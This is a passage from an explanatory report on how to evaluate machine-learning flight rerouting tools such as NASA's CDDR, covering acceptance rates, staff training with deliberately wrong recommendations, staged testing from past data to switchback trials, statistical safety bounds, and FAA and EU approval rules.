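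People also refuse good advice because it is unfamiliar. One controller in the ARTIMATION project was reluctant to use a solution that was not his own, because he might be unable to recover quickly if it went wrong. That concern is sensible when aircraft are already close together, but it matters less before departure, when a dispatcher usually has time to examine an unfamiliar route or ask a colleague.

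### Why an acceptance rate is hard to interpret

Suppose three dispatchers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad. The first checks them carefully, the second accepts seven in ten at random, and the third accepts everything:

| Dispatcher | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 60 | 10 | 70% | 80 |
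| Accepts at random | 49 | 21 | 70% | 58 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 70 |

The first two dispatchers have the same acceptance rate, but one makes far better decisions. The dispatcher with the highest rate accepts every recommendation, including the bad ones. It would be more useful to measure separately the share of good recommendations that people accept and the share of bad ones that they reject. The careful dispatcher scores 86% and 67% on these measures, and the one who accepts everything scores 100% and 0%.

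An acceptance rate does not measure trust. A dispatcher may accept a reroute because there is no time to check it, or refuse one from a trusted tool because the crew is already busy. The rate also depends on how the airline presents the choice. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) describes a randomized trial of flight plans that avoid contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and can warm the climate. Dispatchers used the plans for 15.4% of eligible flights, but that rate reflects the trial's design and may not apply elsewhere.

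Ritchie's *Technology can cut plane contrails by two-thirds* explains that dispatchers in that trial also had a standard plan and had no incentive to choose the alternative. The low acceptance rate therefore does not show that the advice was bad. Contrails fell by only 12% across the eligible flights, largely because so few of them used the new plans.

NASA reports a 62% approval rate for Houston, but it is unclear what the percentage refers to. Even if it were clear, the rate would not show that CDDR's advice was right or that staff trusted it, for the same reasons. To calculate the two better measures, evaluators need to know which recommendations were good. That is hard in live use, because nobody sees what would have happened on the route not flown, but a simulation can include recommendations that are known to be wrong.

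### Practice on wrong recommendations

Controllers already work safely with imperfect tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that this depends on whether controllers can recognize when a tool is dependable and know what to do when it is not. According to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), they learn this by remembering unusual cases from their own work or from colleagues, finding out how a tool works, and comparing it with other tools when in doubt. Their training also teaches them never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision.

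Rerouting staff may not get enough experience to learn the same way. If a tool produces 1,000 candidate reroutes a year, 5% of them are bad, and 40 coordinators share the work, each coordinator will see about one bad reroute a year. Without feedback, they might not recognize it.

Airlines should therefore include wrong recommendations in training, based on the ways a tool is likely to fail. For CDDR, these could include a storm beyond the fix, a wrong runway prediction and a restriction missing from the data. Trainees should also see many good recommendations, so that they don't learn to refuse everything. Instructors can then measure how often trainees accept wrong recommendations or refuse good ones, and explain the correct answers afterwards.

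A short test is not enough to show that a trainee can reliably spot bad recommendations. A trainee who notices only 60% of them has an 8% chance of catching five out of five (0.6⁵), but only a 0.6% chance of catching ten out of ten.

Participants in both European projects saw more use for detailed explanations in training than during live work. TAPAS participants stopped consulting the explanations once they understood the tool's approach. But two ARTIMATION controllers warned that trainees who use such a tool too early might copy its methods before developing their own.

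Controllers in both projects worried about losing skills over time. In a test, the TAPAS team made the conflict-resolution tool malfunction while it was working automatically. The controllers noticed and took over in every run, but Valle and colleagues expected this because the controllers were well trained. A three-day trial cannot show whether people would still cope after years of relying on the tool. Regular practice without the tool would help. For rerouting staff, that means planning by telephone on a simulated storm day.

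### Reasons for refusal

When a dispatcher rejects a Flyways suggestion, the software prompts them for a reason, such as the weather or a route that passes too close to somewhere the aircraft should avoid. Kwon reports that the company uses the answers to improve the tool but filters out some of the data so that the software does not simply learn to copy dispatchers' habits.

Recording why staff reject CDDR's reroutes would distinguish rejections due to a storm from those due to fuel, a small saving or lack of time. The form should take only a click or two, because busy staff have a reason to accept a reroute if rejecting it takes 30 seconds longer. Asking for a reason after a random sample of acceptances would reduce the difference in effort and show what people had checked.

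Staff also need to be able to refuse a recommendation without penalty. US dispatchers have a legal duty to judge whether a flight is safe, but an airline can still pressure them by ranking them on acceptance rates or questioning every refusal that led to a delay. The easiest way to score well would be to accept every recommendation, like the third dispatcher in the example.

Controllers know that such records could be used for or against them. Two of the eight that Fennedy and colleagues interviewed said AI could write incident reports in a way that protected them. A fairer record would preserve what was on the screen when the person accepted or refused a recommendation, including the stated uncertainty and the age of the data. An investigator could then judge the decision by what the person knew when making it.

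### Involving the unions early

Controllers and dispatchers often know about problems that are missing from a tool's data, such as a restriction that a facility applies but hasn't entered in the system. Unions can help developers learn about these problems before the tool goes live, and can negotiate how managers may use records of staff rejecting its recommendations.

NASA brought in the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, before its Houston trial. According to NASA's *DIP Spotlights #4*, the team demonstrated CDDR to the union's new Houston representative in May 2024 and discussed how controllers might use it. Later that month, the team worked through several operational scenarios with United's staff. It also spent several months with local traffic managers to identify their needs and concerns. In February 2025, the union joined NASA and the FAA on a visit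 to United and the Houston facilities to assess how staff were using the tools.

Alaska Airlines also spoke to its dispatchers' union early. Pasha Saleh, then head of corporate development, told Kwon that the airline had made clear "from day one" that Flyways was not meant to remove jobs. The controllers' union, by contrast, said it was not involved in SMART.

No study has compared tools introduced with and without union involvement, so the effect of that involvement on how much staff rely on the tools is unknown. Early involvement at least gives staff a chance to point out what a tool fails to account for before they have to rely on it.

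## What evaluation would show that a tool is safe to deploy?

The safety of a rerouting tool depends on its predictions, on how staff respond and on how the changed traffic affects other flights, so no single test can show that the tool is safe. Developers therefore test in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on programs that learn by trial and error, recommends past scenarios first, then simulated stress tests, replays, shadow mode and a small live release. Developers fully release the tool only after testing the monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old system.

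A tool that advises people also needs to be tested in simulations with those people. The table applies the stages to a tool like CDDR. The limits in the table are illustrative, and evaluators would set real ones from local records.

| Stage | Safety measure | Comparison with present practice | Rule fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Take-off time error on storm days | The forecast staff use now | Pass only if no worse on any type of day |
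| Replay with faults | Sector overloads; advice based on dead data | The same day with the routes actually flown | Stop if the tool uses a feed that has failed |
| Shadow mode | Error for the flights it would reroute; advice into full sectors | The plans staff made that day | Pass if the average error is under two minutes |
| Simulation with staff | Wrong recommendations accepted; workload | The same scenarios without the tool | Stop if staff choose more bad routes with the tool |
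| Limited live use | Late route changes; clearance errors; sector overloads | Randomly chosen days without the tool | Stop at the ninth clearance error in 200 reroutes |
| After launch | The same measures for each facility | Records from limited use | Restore the old version if a facility passes its limit |

Evaluators need to write down the rules of a trial before they see any results. In the American Airlines contrail trial, *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, the team set the end date before the trial began and defined the groups of flights before anyone saw the satellite results. At Dallas, NASA and its partners left seven flights out of their savings analysis as outliers. A rule written in advance would have settled what counted as an outlier.

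### Past data and the days that matter

Tests on past data should use later dates than the training data and, if the tool is meant to spread, airports that the model has never seen. They should also report each type of day separately. Controllers at Dallas approved CDDR reroutes on only 8% of days in the year that Zelinski and colleagues studied. Suppose the tool predicts take-off within five minutes for 30% of flights on those days and for 66% on all other days:

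Average accuracy = 0.08 × 30% + 0.92 × 66% ≈ 63%

NASA's learned models scored an average of 63.7% on this measure at Dallas/Fort Worth. A tool with that average could still be wrong for most flights on the days when people use it.

Storm days also differ in scale. *Identification and Characterization for Disruptions in the U.S. National Airspace System (NAS)* (2025) uses one method to find local, regional and multi-regional disruptions, which could help evaluators choose test days of each size. It also notes that existing disruption plans concentrate on emergency weather routes and neglect the coordinated recovery afterwards. Evaluators should report results for recovery separately, because CDDR's largest arrival savings came from reroutes after storms had passed.

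Some types of day will be rare in the test data. If only three days had a closed runway, the evaluator should report the sample as three days, not as the 2,700 flights that left on them, because flights on the same day share weather and queues.

Testing on past data can reveal a poor model with little effort, but it can't show what staff would do with the model's advice or how traffic would change if they followed it.

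### Replaying bad days with added faults

In a replay, the evaluator feeds the tool a recorded day of traffic, assumes that people accept its recommendations and simulates the resulting traffic. The evaluator also simulates the day with its original routes to see whether the tool would have overfilled more sectors than staff did.

The evaluator can then introduce faults, such as freezing the feed of traffic restrictions for half an hour, hiding a runway closure or setting every predicted take-off time five minutes too early, and measure how long the tool takes to withdraw the affected recommendations.

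A harder test requires many flights to replan at once. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) describes one for drone traffic, in which two companies manage 40 planned flights and a single new airspace restriction forces all of them to replan. The equivalent for airline traffic would close a busy route while 40 reroutes are waiting for approval, and count how many flights the tool sends into each remaining sector.

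Evaluators can also use a program to search for dangerous combinations they haven't thought of. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for simulated aircraft to come dangerously close while using ACAS X, a collision avoidance system then under development. It also used a differential test to look for situations where the new system fails and the existing one does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied the search to predictions made by aircraft flight computers.

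For a rerouting tool, the search could vary storm movement, pushback times and missing restrictions until a sector exceeds its traffic limit. A differential version would look for days when the tool overfills a sector that traffic managers had kept within its limit. The search shows how the tool can fail but not how often, and it may find no failures only because it was too short.

In October 2024, NASA demonstrated CDDR to a university project led by Mark Hansen at Berkeley, called Stress Testing and Hardening the NAS (the national airspace system). NASA says the two teams discussed the data and the prediction software, but does not report that the project stress-tested CDDR.

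#### Checking the simulator

A simulator can be wrong too. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) checked theirs against recorded exercises from a British controller training college. They gave the simulator the same instructions that trainees had issued and compared the simulated flight paths with the recorded ones. Instructors suggested limits on the difference of 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically, half the distances that controllers must keep between aircraft, because smaller errors were unlikely to create or remove a conflict. In the worst of the three exercises, 7.9% of aircraft exceeded a limit, and the team examined those by hand.

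Those limits suit a test of separation between aircraft. A simulator for reroutes has to accurately reproduce queue lengths and the number of flights in each sector, and an error of two miles hardly matters for either. It also has to reproduce the delays that occur when people are busy. If simulated controllers approve every reroute in one minute, the replay won't reproduce the workload that led controllers at Dallas to leave many requests unapproved.

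### What shadow mode can and cannot test

Shadow mode adds live data, with their real gaps and delays. It also allows a cleaner check of the predicted waits on filed routes, because nearly every flight the tool selects keeps its filed route, whereas in live use only those whose reroutes staff turned down do. If the errors have a standard deviation of 6.3 minutes, as take-off errors did at Dallas/Fort Worth, 150 such flights would give the average error to within about a minute. If the predicted waits were well above the actual waits on average, the tool would be overestimating its savings.

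In shadow mode, the tool's recommendations are hidden from users, so no flight takes the alternative route and the savings remain predictions. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), based on interviews with engineers, concludes that shadow mode cannot evaluate products with a feedback loop, such as recommender systems, because users never respond to the hidden predictions. A rerouting tool has such a loop because the flights it reroutes change later traffic forecasts. If it recommends the same half-empty sector to five flights in shadow mode, none of them goes there, and the next forecast still shows the sector half empty. To detect crowding, the evaluator has to add the hidden reroutes to a simulation that runs alongside the shadow test.

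One of the engineers used shadow mode to reject ideas that would have failed later. Shadow mode is sensible for that purpose here too, since a tool that fails in it is not ready. Passing is not enough, because the tool also has to work with people.

### Simulation with working staff

Carvell and colleagues also show why a safety test should measure more than accidents and near misses. They tested two programs that issue instructions to aircraft, one built from controllers' rules and one that searches for efficient paths. Each program handled three half-hour exercises that the developers had not seen, and instructors graded it as they would a trainee.

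Neither program let aircraft come closer together than the minimum distance, but both failed on safety. For the rule-based program, the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to leave aircraft on paths that stay safe without further instructions, but the programs sometimes relied on everything going as predicted.

A reroute may look fine on the forecast but fail if the storm moves 20 miles, taxiing takes 15 minutes longer or one more flight enters the sector. Experienced dispatchers and traffic managers could grade recommendations on whether they leave room for such changes.

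Expert grades need checking too. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, but one strict or lenient grader could still change a result, so several graders should score each run.

The developers revised the rule-based program after the first assessment in January 2025. In August it passed on controlling, planning and coordination, but failed again on safety. If the August assessment used the same three exercises, part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises, since the developers had read the assessor's comments. If a rerouting tool fails, assessors should use new scenarios when they retest it.

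In a test of a rerouting tool, each staff member would handle some storms with the tool and others without it, in varying order. The evaluator would plant errors in the tool's recommendations, such as a route through a storm or one that needs more fuel than the flight carries. The main measure would be how often staff choose such routes with and without the tool, because people also make bad choices unaided.

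The simulation has to include conversation, which takes up much of the time in a reroute. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) describes a workload experiment with Phoenix arrivals in which three people played the pilots and talked to the controllers. A reroute test would also need someone to play the dispatcher. Participants should also use the screens they have at work. Coupe and colleagues report that controllers at Dallas had to use NASA's tool alongside separate FAA systems, which sometimes prevented approvals when the controllers were busy.

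Even in a realistic simulation, volunteers know that someone is watching them, so they will probably check recommendations more carefully than they would at the end of an ordinary night shift.

### What 180 safe reroutes prove

Suppose 180 reroutes pass without a particular harm, such as an aircraft flying the wrong route towards other traffic. That is nearly four years of reroutes at Dallas, at about four a month. If the harm has probability p on each reroute and the reroutes are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁸⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

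(1 − p)¹⁸⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/180) ≈ 0.0165, or about 1 in 60

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, calls this shortcut the rule of three. To bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 reroutes without the harm, which would take more than 6,000 years at four reroutes a month.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that these cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries.

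The same medical guide warns that zero recorded events does not mean zero harm, and asks how thoroughly the researchers looked. Independence is another weak point, because reroutes on the same stormy day share the same forecasts and the same tired staff. Both problems weaken the evidence from the 180 reroutes:

| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Independent reroutes, every harm recorded | 1 in 60 reroutes |
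| Independent reroutes, 30% of harms recorded | 1 in 18 reroutes |
| Six reroutes a day, with a correlation of 0.2 between them | About 1 in 30 reroutes |
| Six reroutes a day that all succeed or all fail together | About 1 in 10 days |

In the third row, because of the correlation, 180 reroutes provide only as much information as 180 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 90 independent ones. In the last row, the evaluator has observed only 30 days.

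Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when failures may cluster, a perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is probably because an isolated failure followed by successes is evidence against clustering, whereas a perfect record could be a long lucky run. They also found that each failure greatly increases the testing required. Even if reroutes were independent, a single harm would raise the number of reroutes needed for the 1 in 100,000 bound from 300,000 to about 474,000.

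### Smaller events and a safety argument

Evaluators can learn faster from leading indicators, which are events that can precede harm and happen more often than harm itself, such as crews loading a new route incorrectly. If crews make this error on one in 50 reroutes, 3,000 reroutes will produce about 60 errors, enough to estimate the error rate and compare it with the rate for other late route changes.

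To calculate the risk of a collision from these errors, the evaluator has to estimate how often each remaining barrier fails. The crew might miss the error, the controller might notice it too late, and another aircraft might be in the way. Multiplying these probabilities lets the evaluator estimate a very small risk with a manageable amount of testing, but the estimate is valid only if the failures are independent.

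Suppose each of three barriers fails 1% of the time on ordinary days and 50% of the time on the worst 1% of days. Each then fails 1.49% of the time on average:

Assuming independence: 0.0149³ ≈ 1 in 300,000

Allowing for bad days: 0.99 × 0.01³ + 0.01 × 0.5³ ≈ 1 in 800

The first result would meet a target of 1 in 100,000, but the real risk is more than 100 times that target. Evaluators therefore need to measure how barriers perform together during storms, when controllers, crews and dispatchers are all busy.

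A safety case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim that the tool is safe enough. It states each assumption so that others can challenge it. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) use the same structure in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* for the claim that the British simulator is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. They divide this claim into smaller ones, each with the evidence it requires, but do not yet consider the overall claim proven.

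A safety case for CDDR might claim that its reroutes leave flights no less safe than present practice:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reroutes do not overfill sectors | Replays of storm days; sector alerts in live use | Simulated traffic responds as real traffic would |
| Crews fly the route that controllers cleared | Recorded flight paths | The recordings reveal every wrong turn |
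| Staff reject unsuitable routes | Planted errors in simulation | Staff are as alert at work as in a test |
| The tool stops when its data stop | Replays with broken feeds | The team has tried the important faults |

If live use contradicts an assumption, the claim that rests on it needs new evidence. A safety case can still be badly wrong if its writers overlook a hazard, so someone outside the development team should look for missing claims.

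### A trial that alternates days

Limited live use should start small and grow as evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which links each stage of a release to a cautious prediction of how long the system will run without failure. A simpler formula shows the idea. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after n reroutes without a failure, the chance that the next m will also have none is:

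(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 180 reroutes without a failure, there is a 90% chance that the next 20 will also be free of failures. After 1,800, the same chance applies to the next 200. A 10% chance of failure might be tolerable if the failure is a brief sector overload, but not if it is a collision, so the earlier stages of evaluation have to come first.

#### Spillover between flights

An experiment that offers the tool to randomly chosen flights and compares them with the rest can underestimate the tool's benefit, because rerouting one flight can also save time for others. In the earlier Miami example, the rerouted flight saves 17 minutes and ten flights behind it save four minutes each, for a total of 57 minutes. If those ten are in the comparison group, the measured difference is only 17 − 4 = 13 minutes.

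The distortion is worse for safety measurements. If rerouted flights overfill a sector, the comparison flights passing through it are handled by the same overworked controller. Both groups then face the same danger, so the experiment shows no difference between them.

A switchback trial avoids this by turning the tool on and off for the whole area. Evaluators could randomly assign each day to have the tool on or off, switching at four in the morning, when few aircraft are flying. On days with the tool off, staff would plan as they do now while it ran in shadow mode, with its recommendations hidden from them. Evaluators could then compare the flights it would have rerouted on those days with similar flights on days when staff used it.

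Effects can still carry over from one day to the next. An aircraft that ends the evening in the wrong city may be delayed the next morning. Hu and Wager (2022) found in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* that when such effects fade steadily, the error of a standard switchback falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the trial. Halving the error therefore requires a trial eight times as long, compared with four times as long if nothing carries over. Discarding data from just after each switch recovers most of the lost efficiency.

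Longer periods leave more time for effects to fade, but they allow fewer comparisons, as *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) points out. Discarding a few hours of data does not remove what people have learned. A dispatcher who discovers a good southern route from the tool on Monday can use it without the tool on Tuesday, which makes days with and without the tool more alike.

Effects can also spread between places. Dallas and Houston exchange traffic, so a reroute in one can add to the load in the other. *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (2023) deals with this by grouping places and times into blocks that switch together.

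#### Two trials in real airspace

*Operational Live-Trial for Contrail Prevention at the Maastricht Upper Area Control*, by Ehrmanntraut, Sitova and colleagues, describes a trial in busy European airspace. Between January and October 2021, controllers moved 212 aircraft up or down to prevent contrails. They did this every other day, and the remaining days served for comparison.

The trial showed that controllers could work this way, but traffic was too light during the pandemic to reveal any effect on capacity. So in 2023 the centre ran a three-day simulation with moderate traffic (Sitova and Ehrmanntraut, 2023). A rerouting tool used live only in quiet months would need a similar test before the storm season.

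The American Airlines trial randomly assigned city pairs, such as Dallas to London, instead of days. Every two or three weeks, each pair had an even chance of getting the contrail plans. With only 28 pairs, the two groups had different mixes of aircraft. Boeing 777s made up 74% of the comparison flights but 50% of those offered the plans. Flights offered the plans appeared to use 7.2% less fuel, but adjusting for aircraft type reduced the difference to 0.55%.

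The team tested its main result by shuffling individual flights between the groups, although the trial had assigned whole city pairs to a group for weeks at a time. Flights on one route in the same two weeks share weather, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-value of 0.011 suggests. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), on internet traffic, describes a more cautious approach that treats each period with the treatment on or off as roughly one data point.

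To judge safety, evaluators of a rerouting tool should count every flight that was offered a reroute. In the contrail trial, contrails fell by 62% on the 112 flights that followed the new plans, but by 12% across all flights offered them. Dispatchers in the trial said they used the plans less when they were busy. If dispatchers accept reroutes mostly in quiet hours, the accepted ones will look safe even if the tool distracts staff during storms.

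#### How long the trial would take

Controllers at Dallas approved reroutes on about 29 days in a year, so a trial would have about 15 such days with the tool and 15 without. Suppose each has an average of 20 sector alerts, with a standard deviation of 10. The 95% margin on the difference would be:

1.96 × 10 × √(2/15) ≈ 7 alerts a day

Even if the two averages came out equal, the tool could be adding seven alerts a day, or 36%, so "no significant difference" should not count as a pass. It would be better to require the whole margin of error to be below an agreed limit, such as two extra alerts a day. Testing for that would take about 190 such days of each kind, or 13 years at Dallas. Pooling data from ten areas with separate storms could cut that to a little over a year.

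### When to stop

Use of the tool should stop immediately after some events, such as a loss of separation following a reroute that the tool should never have proposed. For more common errors, the rule for stopping has to allow for chance variation in how often they occur.

Suppose crews misload 2% of late route changes under present practice. Evaluators would then expect four errors in 200 reroutes. If they stop the tool at the ninth error, they have about a 2% chance of stopping a tool that is no worse than present practice, and about an 85% chance of stopping one that triples the error rate. At Dallas, 200 reroutes would take four years, so a small programme would have to pool data from several areas.

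The count should not depend on voluntary reports, because staff may report more when a tool is new and less once used to it. Evaluators could instead compare each aircraft's recorded path with its cleared route. They would still have to ask a controller whether a difference was an error or a turn the controller had ordered.

### Testing an updated model

Developers will keep changing the tool, and a change can undo earlier evidence. How much to test again depends on what has changed:

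| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Newer training data only | Past data for each type of day; shadow mode beside the current version |
| A new input or type of route | The same, plus replay with faults |
| A new screen, approver or rule for listing flights | Simulation with staff; limited live use |
| A new airport | Every stage, though familiar staff may need less simulation |

Higher average accuracy is not enough to approve an update. Suppose the old model gets the runway right for 9,300 of 10,000 flights and the new one for 9,400. The new model may have corrected 500 errors and introduced 400. If those 400 all occur when the airport changes direction in a storm, the update is more dangerous despite being more accurate. Running both versions on the same flights would show which errors are new and when they occur.

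NASA released a new version of CDDR in November 2024, about a month after the FAA approved the tool for Houston. The release improved the models, added new types of route and made Houston Center an additional approver. NASA had agreed the requirements with its partners in August, so the FAA's safety panel may have considered these changes in advance. According to the table above, the changes would still require repeating nearly every test, including a check that the new models behaved as expected on live data.

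Old evidence keeps some of its value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of a self-driving car's record still counts. In the paper's example, the car moves from winter to summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

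For CDDR, the order of the seasons would matter because a clean record from the spring storms might count as evidence that the tool is safe in a quiet autumn, but a clean record from autumn would be weak evidence for the following spring. The example also keeps the software fixed, and the researchers leave software updates to future work, so their ratio of about eight to one does not apply to a retrained model.

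### The cost of waiting

Testing delays the tool's benefits. Transport & Environment (2026), a campaign group, argues that waiting for perfect data before rerouting flights around contrails could lock in years of avoidable warming, while acting on a wrong forecast would at worst burn a little extra fuel. That worst case leaves out the extra work for controllers and the chance of a misloaded route, both of which matter more if the changes come shortly before take-off.

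The downside of waiting to deploy CDDR is modest. At the approval rate in Dallas, it is projected to save about 100 hours of delay a year across ten areas, so six months of testing would mean about 50 more hours of delay. The argument against waiting is stronger for a nationwide system, especially if it improves safety by preventing sector overloads.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a dilemma in which only large-scale use can remove the remaining uncertainty, but that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. The paper proposes combining testing and careful engineering with feedback after launch and a good safety culture.

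How long to wait depends partly on how quickly someone would notice a fault. Suppose a good tool prevents ten sector overloads a month and a faulty one causes 50. A three-month test would reveal the fault for certain. The table shows the expected number of overloads prevented in the first year:

| Chance that the tool is good | Test for three months first | Launch now, fault found after a month | Launch now, fault not found all year |
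|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 35 | −240 |
| 80% | 72 | 86 | −24 |
| 95% | 86 | 112 | 84 |

With good monitoring, launching at once is better when the tool is already likely to be good. Without monitoring, testing first is better in all three cases, though only very slightly at 95%.

This calculation supports an early, limited launch when the possible harms are ones that staff can count within weeks and reverse by switching the tool off. To recognize 50 extra overloads, staff need to know the usual number, so the tool has to run in shadow mode first. The calculation does not apply to collisions, because the first sign of a fault could be an accident.

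## How do regulators approve these tools, and what happened with SMART?

In the United States, the FAA assesses a rerouting tool as a change to its own air traffic system, and an airline assesses it again as a change to its operations. Europe has comparable assessments. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires the tool to have the kind of certificate an aircraft needs. Both are developing rules for machine learning, mainly for systems whose failure could directly cause an accident. A tool that only advises planners tends to face lighter requirements.

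| Rule or standard | Status | Does it cover an advisory planning tool? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA Safety Risk Management | In force | Yes, if the tool could affect the safety of air traffic services |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | First version published in 2024 | Its principles are relevant, but it sets no requirements |
| White House memorandum on federal AI use | Issued in April 2025 | Possibly, depending on how much staff rely on the output |
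| EU Regulation 2017/373 | In force | Yes, if an air traffic or flow management provider uses it |
| EASA guidance on trustworthy AI | Second issue published in 2024; rules proposed in November 2025 | Yes, with fewer objectives for low-risk tools |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Indirectly, through aviation rules |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Drafting began in 2019 | Only if the tool counts as safety-related |

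### Safety Risk Management at the FAA

Safety Risk Management (SRM) is the FAA's formal process for finding hazards in a change and judging whether their risk is acceptable. It applies to new procedures and equipment as well as software. The process has five steps, shown here for one of CDDR's hazards:

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Describe the change | Airlines can request reroutes through a shared screen, and air traffic control approves them |
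| Identify the hazards | Five reroutes send flights into the same sector within 15 minutes |
| Analyse the risk | An overloaded controller could let two aircraft get too close, but this would be rare |
| Assess the risk | The combination of severity and likelihood gives a medium risk |
| Treat the risk | Add a shared count of reroutes and check sector alerts every month |

A panel of people who know the operation usually rates each hazard's severity on a five-level scale from minimal to catastrophic, and its likelihood from frequent to extremely improbable. A matrix turns the two ratings into a high, medium or low risk. The FAA cannot go ahead with a high-risk change until it has reduced the risk, but it can accept a medium risk if it monitors the hazard. A manager with the right authority then signs a document accepting the remaining risk.

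The likelihood rating depends on how often people will use the tool. Suppose one reroute in 100,000 leads to a serious loss of separation. With four reroutes a month, as at Dallas, that would happen about once every 2,000 years, but with 80 a day nationwide, every three or four years. A panel's approval of a small trial therefore doesn't settle whether national use is safe.

The panel also depends on what its members can foresee. Controllers have seen how crews misread clearances, but they are less likely to know that a model trained during runway construction may keep avoiding the runway after it reopens, so the developers have to tell them.

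The FAA both runs and regulates the air traffic system. If a hazard's initial risk is high, a separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, has to approve the safety controls. If the panel rates every hazard as medium or low, the part of the FAA that wants to use the tool can generally accept the risk itself. A planning tool is likely to get such ratings because controllers still keep aircraft safely apart.

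Under Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, airlines must have a safety management system and use it to analyse new systems before adopting them. An airline must therefore assess a rerouting tool itself even if the FAA has approved it, and its assessment has to cover matters such as fuel planning and the dispatcher's workload.

### New American rules for AI

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. CDDR's runway and taxi models are learned AI, because NASA trains them offline and releases them as new versions. A prediction interval that widens each time the actual value falls outside it would be a simple kind of learning AI.

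A safety panel can examine a fixed model and require a new assessment when the developers replace it. If a model changes every day, the panel has to assess the process that updates it and limit how much the model can change. The roadmap proposes working incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing aviation safety methods. But it is a plan for future work, so developers cannot get a tool approved by following it.

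The White House Office of Management and Budget set more immediate requirements in April 2025 with Memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI that performs safety-critical functions in traffic control systems is presumed to be "high-impact". Agencies must test high-impact AI before deploying it, assess its effects with an independent review, and train its operators.

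The memorandum may not cover SMART. It defines high-impact AI as a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The FAA could argue that SMART's predictions are only one of many things its staff consider. But a specialist who would not have proposed a reroute without SMART's prediction has arguably relied on it heavily, even if others then reviewed the proposal. An agency that decides a listed use is not high-impact must record that decision in writing.

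### Europe's assessment of changes

In Europe, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 covers changes to an air traffic provider's "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment. It sets different tests for the various organizations that might use a rerouting tool.

An air traffic control provider must show that a change will be acceptably safe. It identifies hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks and decides what to monitor afterwards. A flow management provider instead makes a safety support assessment, which must show that the service will behave as specified, and only as specified, in its intended conditions. The requirements differ because controllers handle the aircraft, and a flow manager cannot show that a whole sector is safe without knowing how its controllers work.

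The second test is hard for a learned model to meet. Suppose the specification is that the predicted take-off time will be within five minutes of the real one for 65% of flights. The provider would then have to show that this holds in every condition in which staff will use the tool, including storms, or state clearly when they must not use it.

The provider has to notify its regulator of the change, but the regulator does not review every case. It decides which changes to review based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the provider's argument is to be complex or unfamiliar. The first machine-learning rerouting tool at a centre would probably count as unfamiliar, which is a reason to review it even if the consequences seem minor.

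EU rules from 2023 on ground equipment make a similar distinction. Equipment that supports the separation of aircraft needs a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Flow management equipment generally needs only a statement that it meets the requirements. An airline that buys a rerouting tool for its dispatchers assesses it under its own safety management system, as in the US.

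### EASA's guidance and the AI Act

EASA's guidance on machine learning, whose second issue came out in 2024, groups AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as part of a team. The guidance leaves Level 3, which covers advanced automation, for later. CDDR would probably be Level 1B, which covers systems that help people choose between actions.

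The guidance covers air traffic management as well as aircraft. Under it, developers should define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, check that the training data represent those conditions, and monitor for cases outside them. It also covers explanations and the risk that people rely too much on the system. The number of objectives depends on the system's level and on how serious a failure could be, so an advisory tool has fewer to meet.

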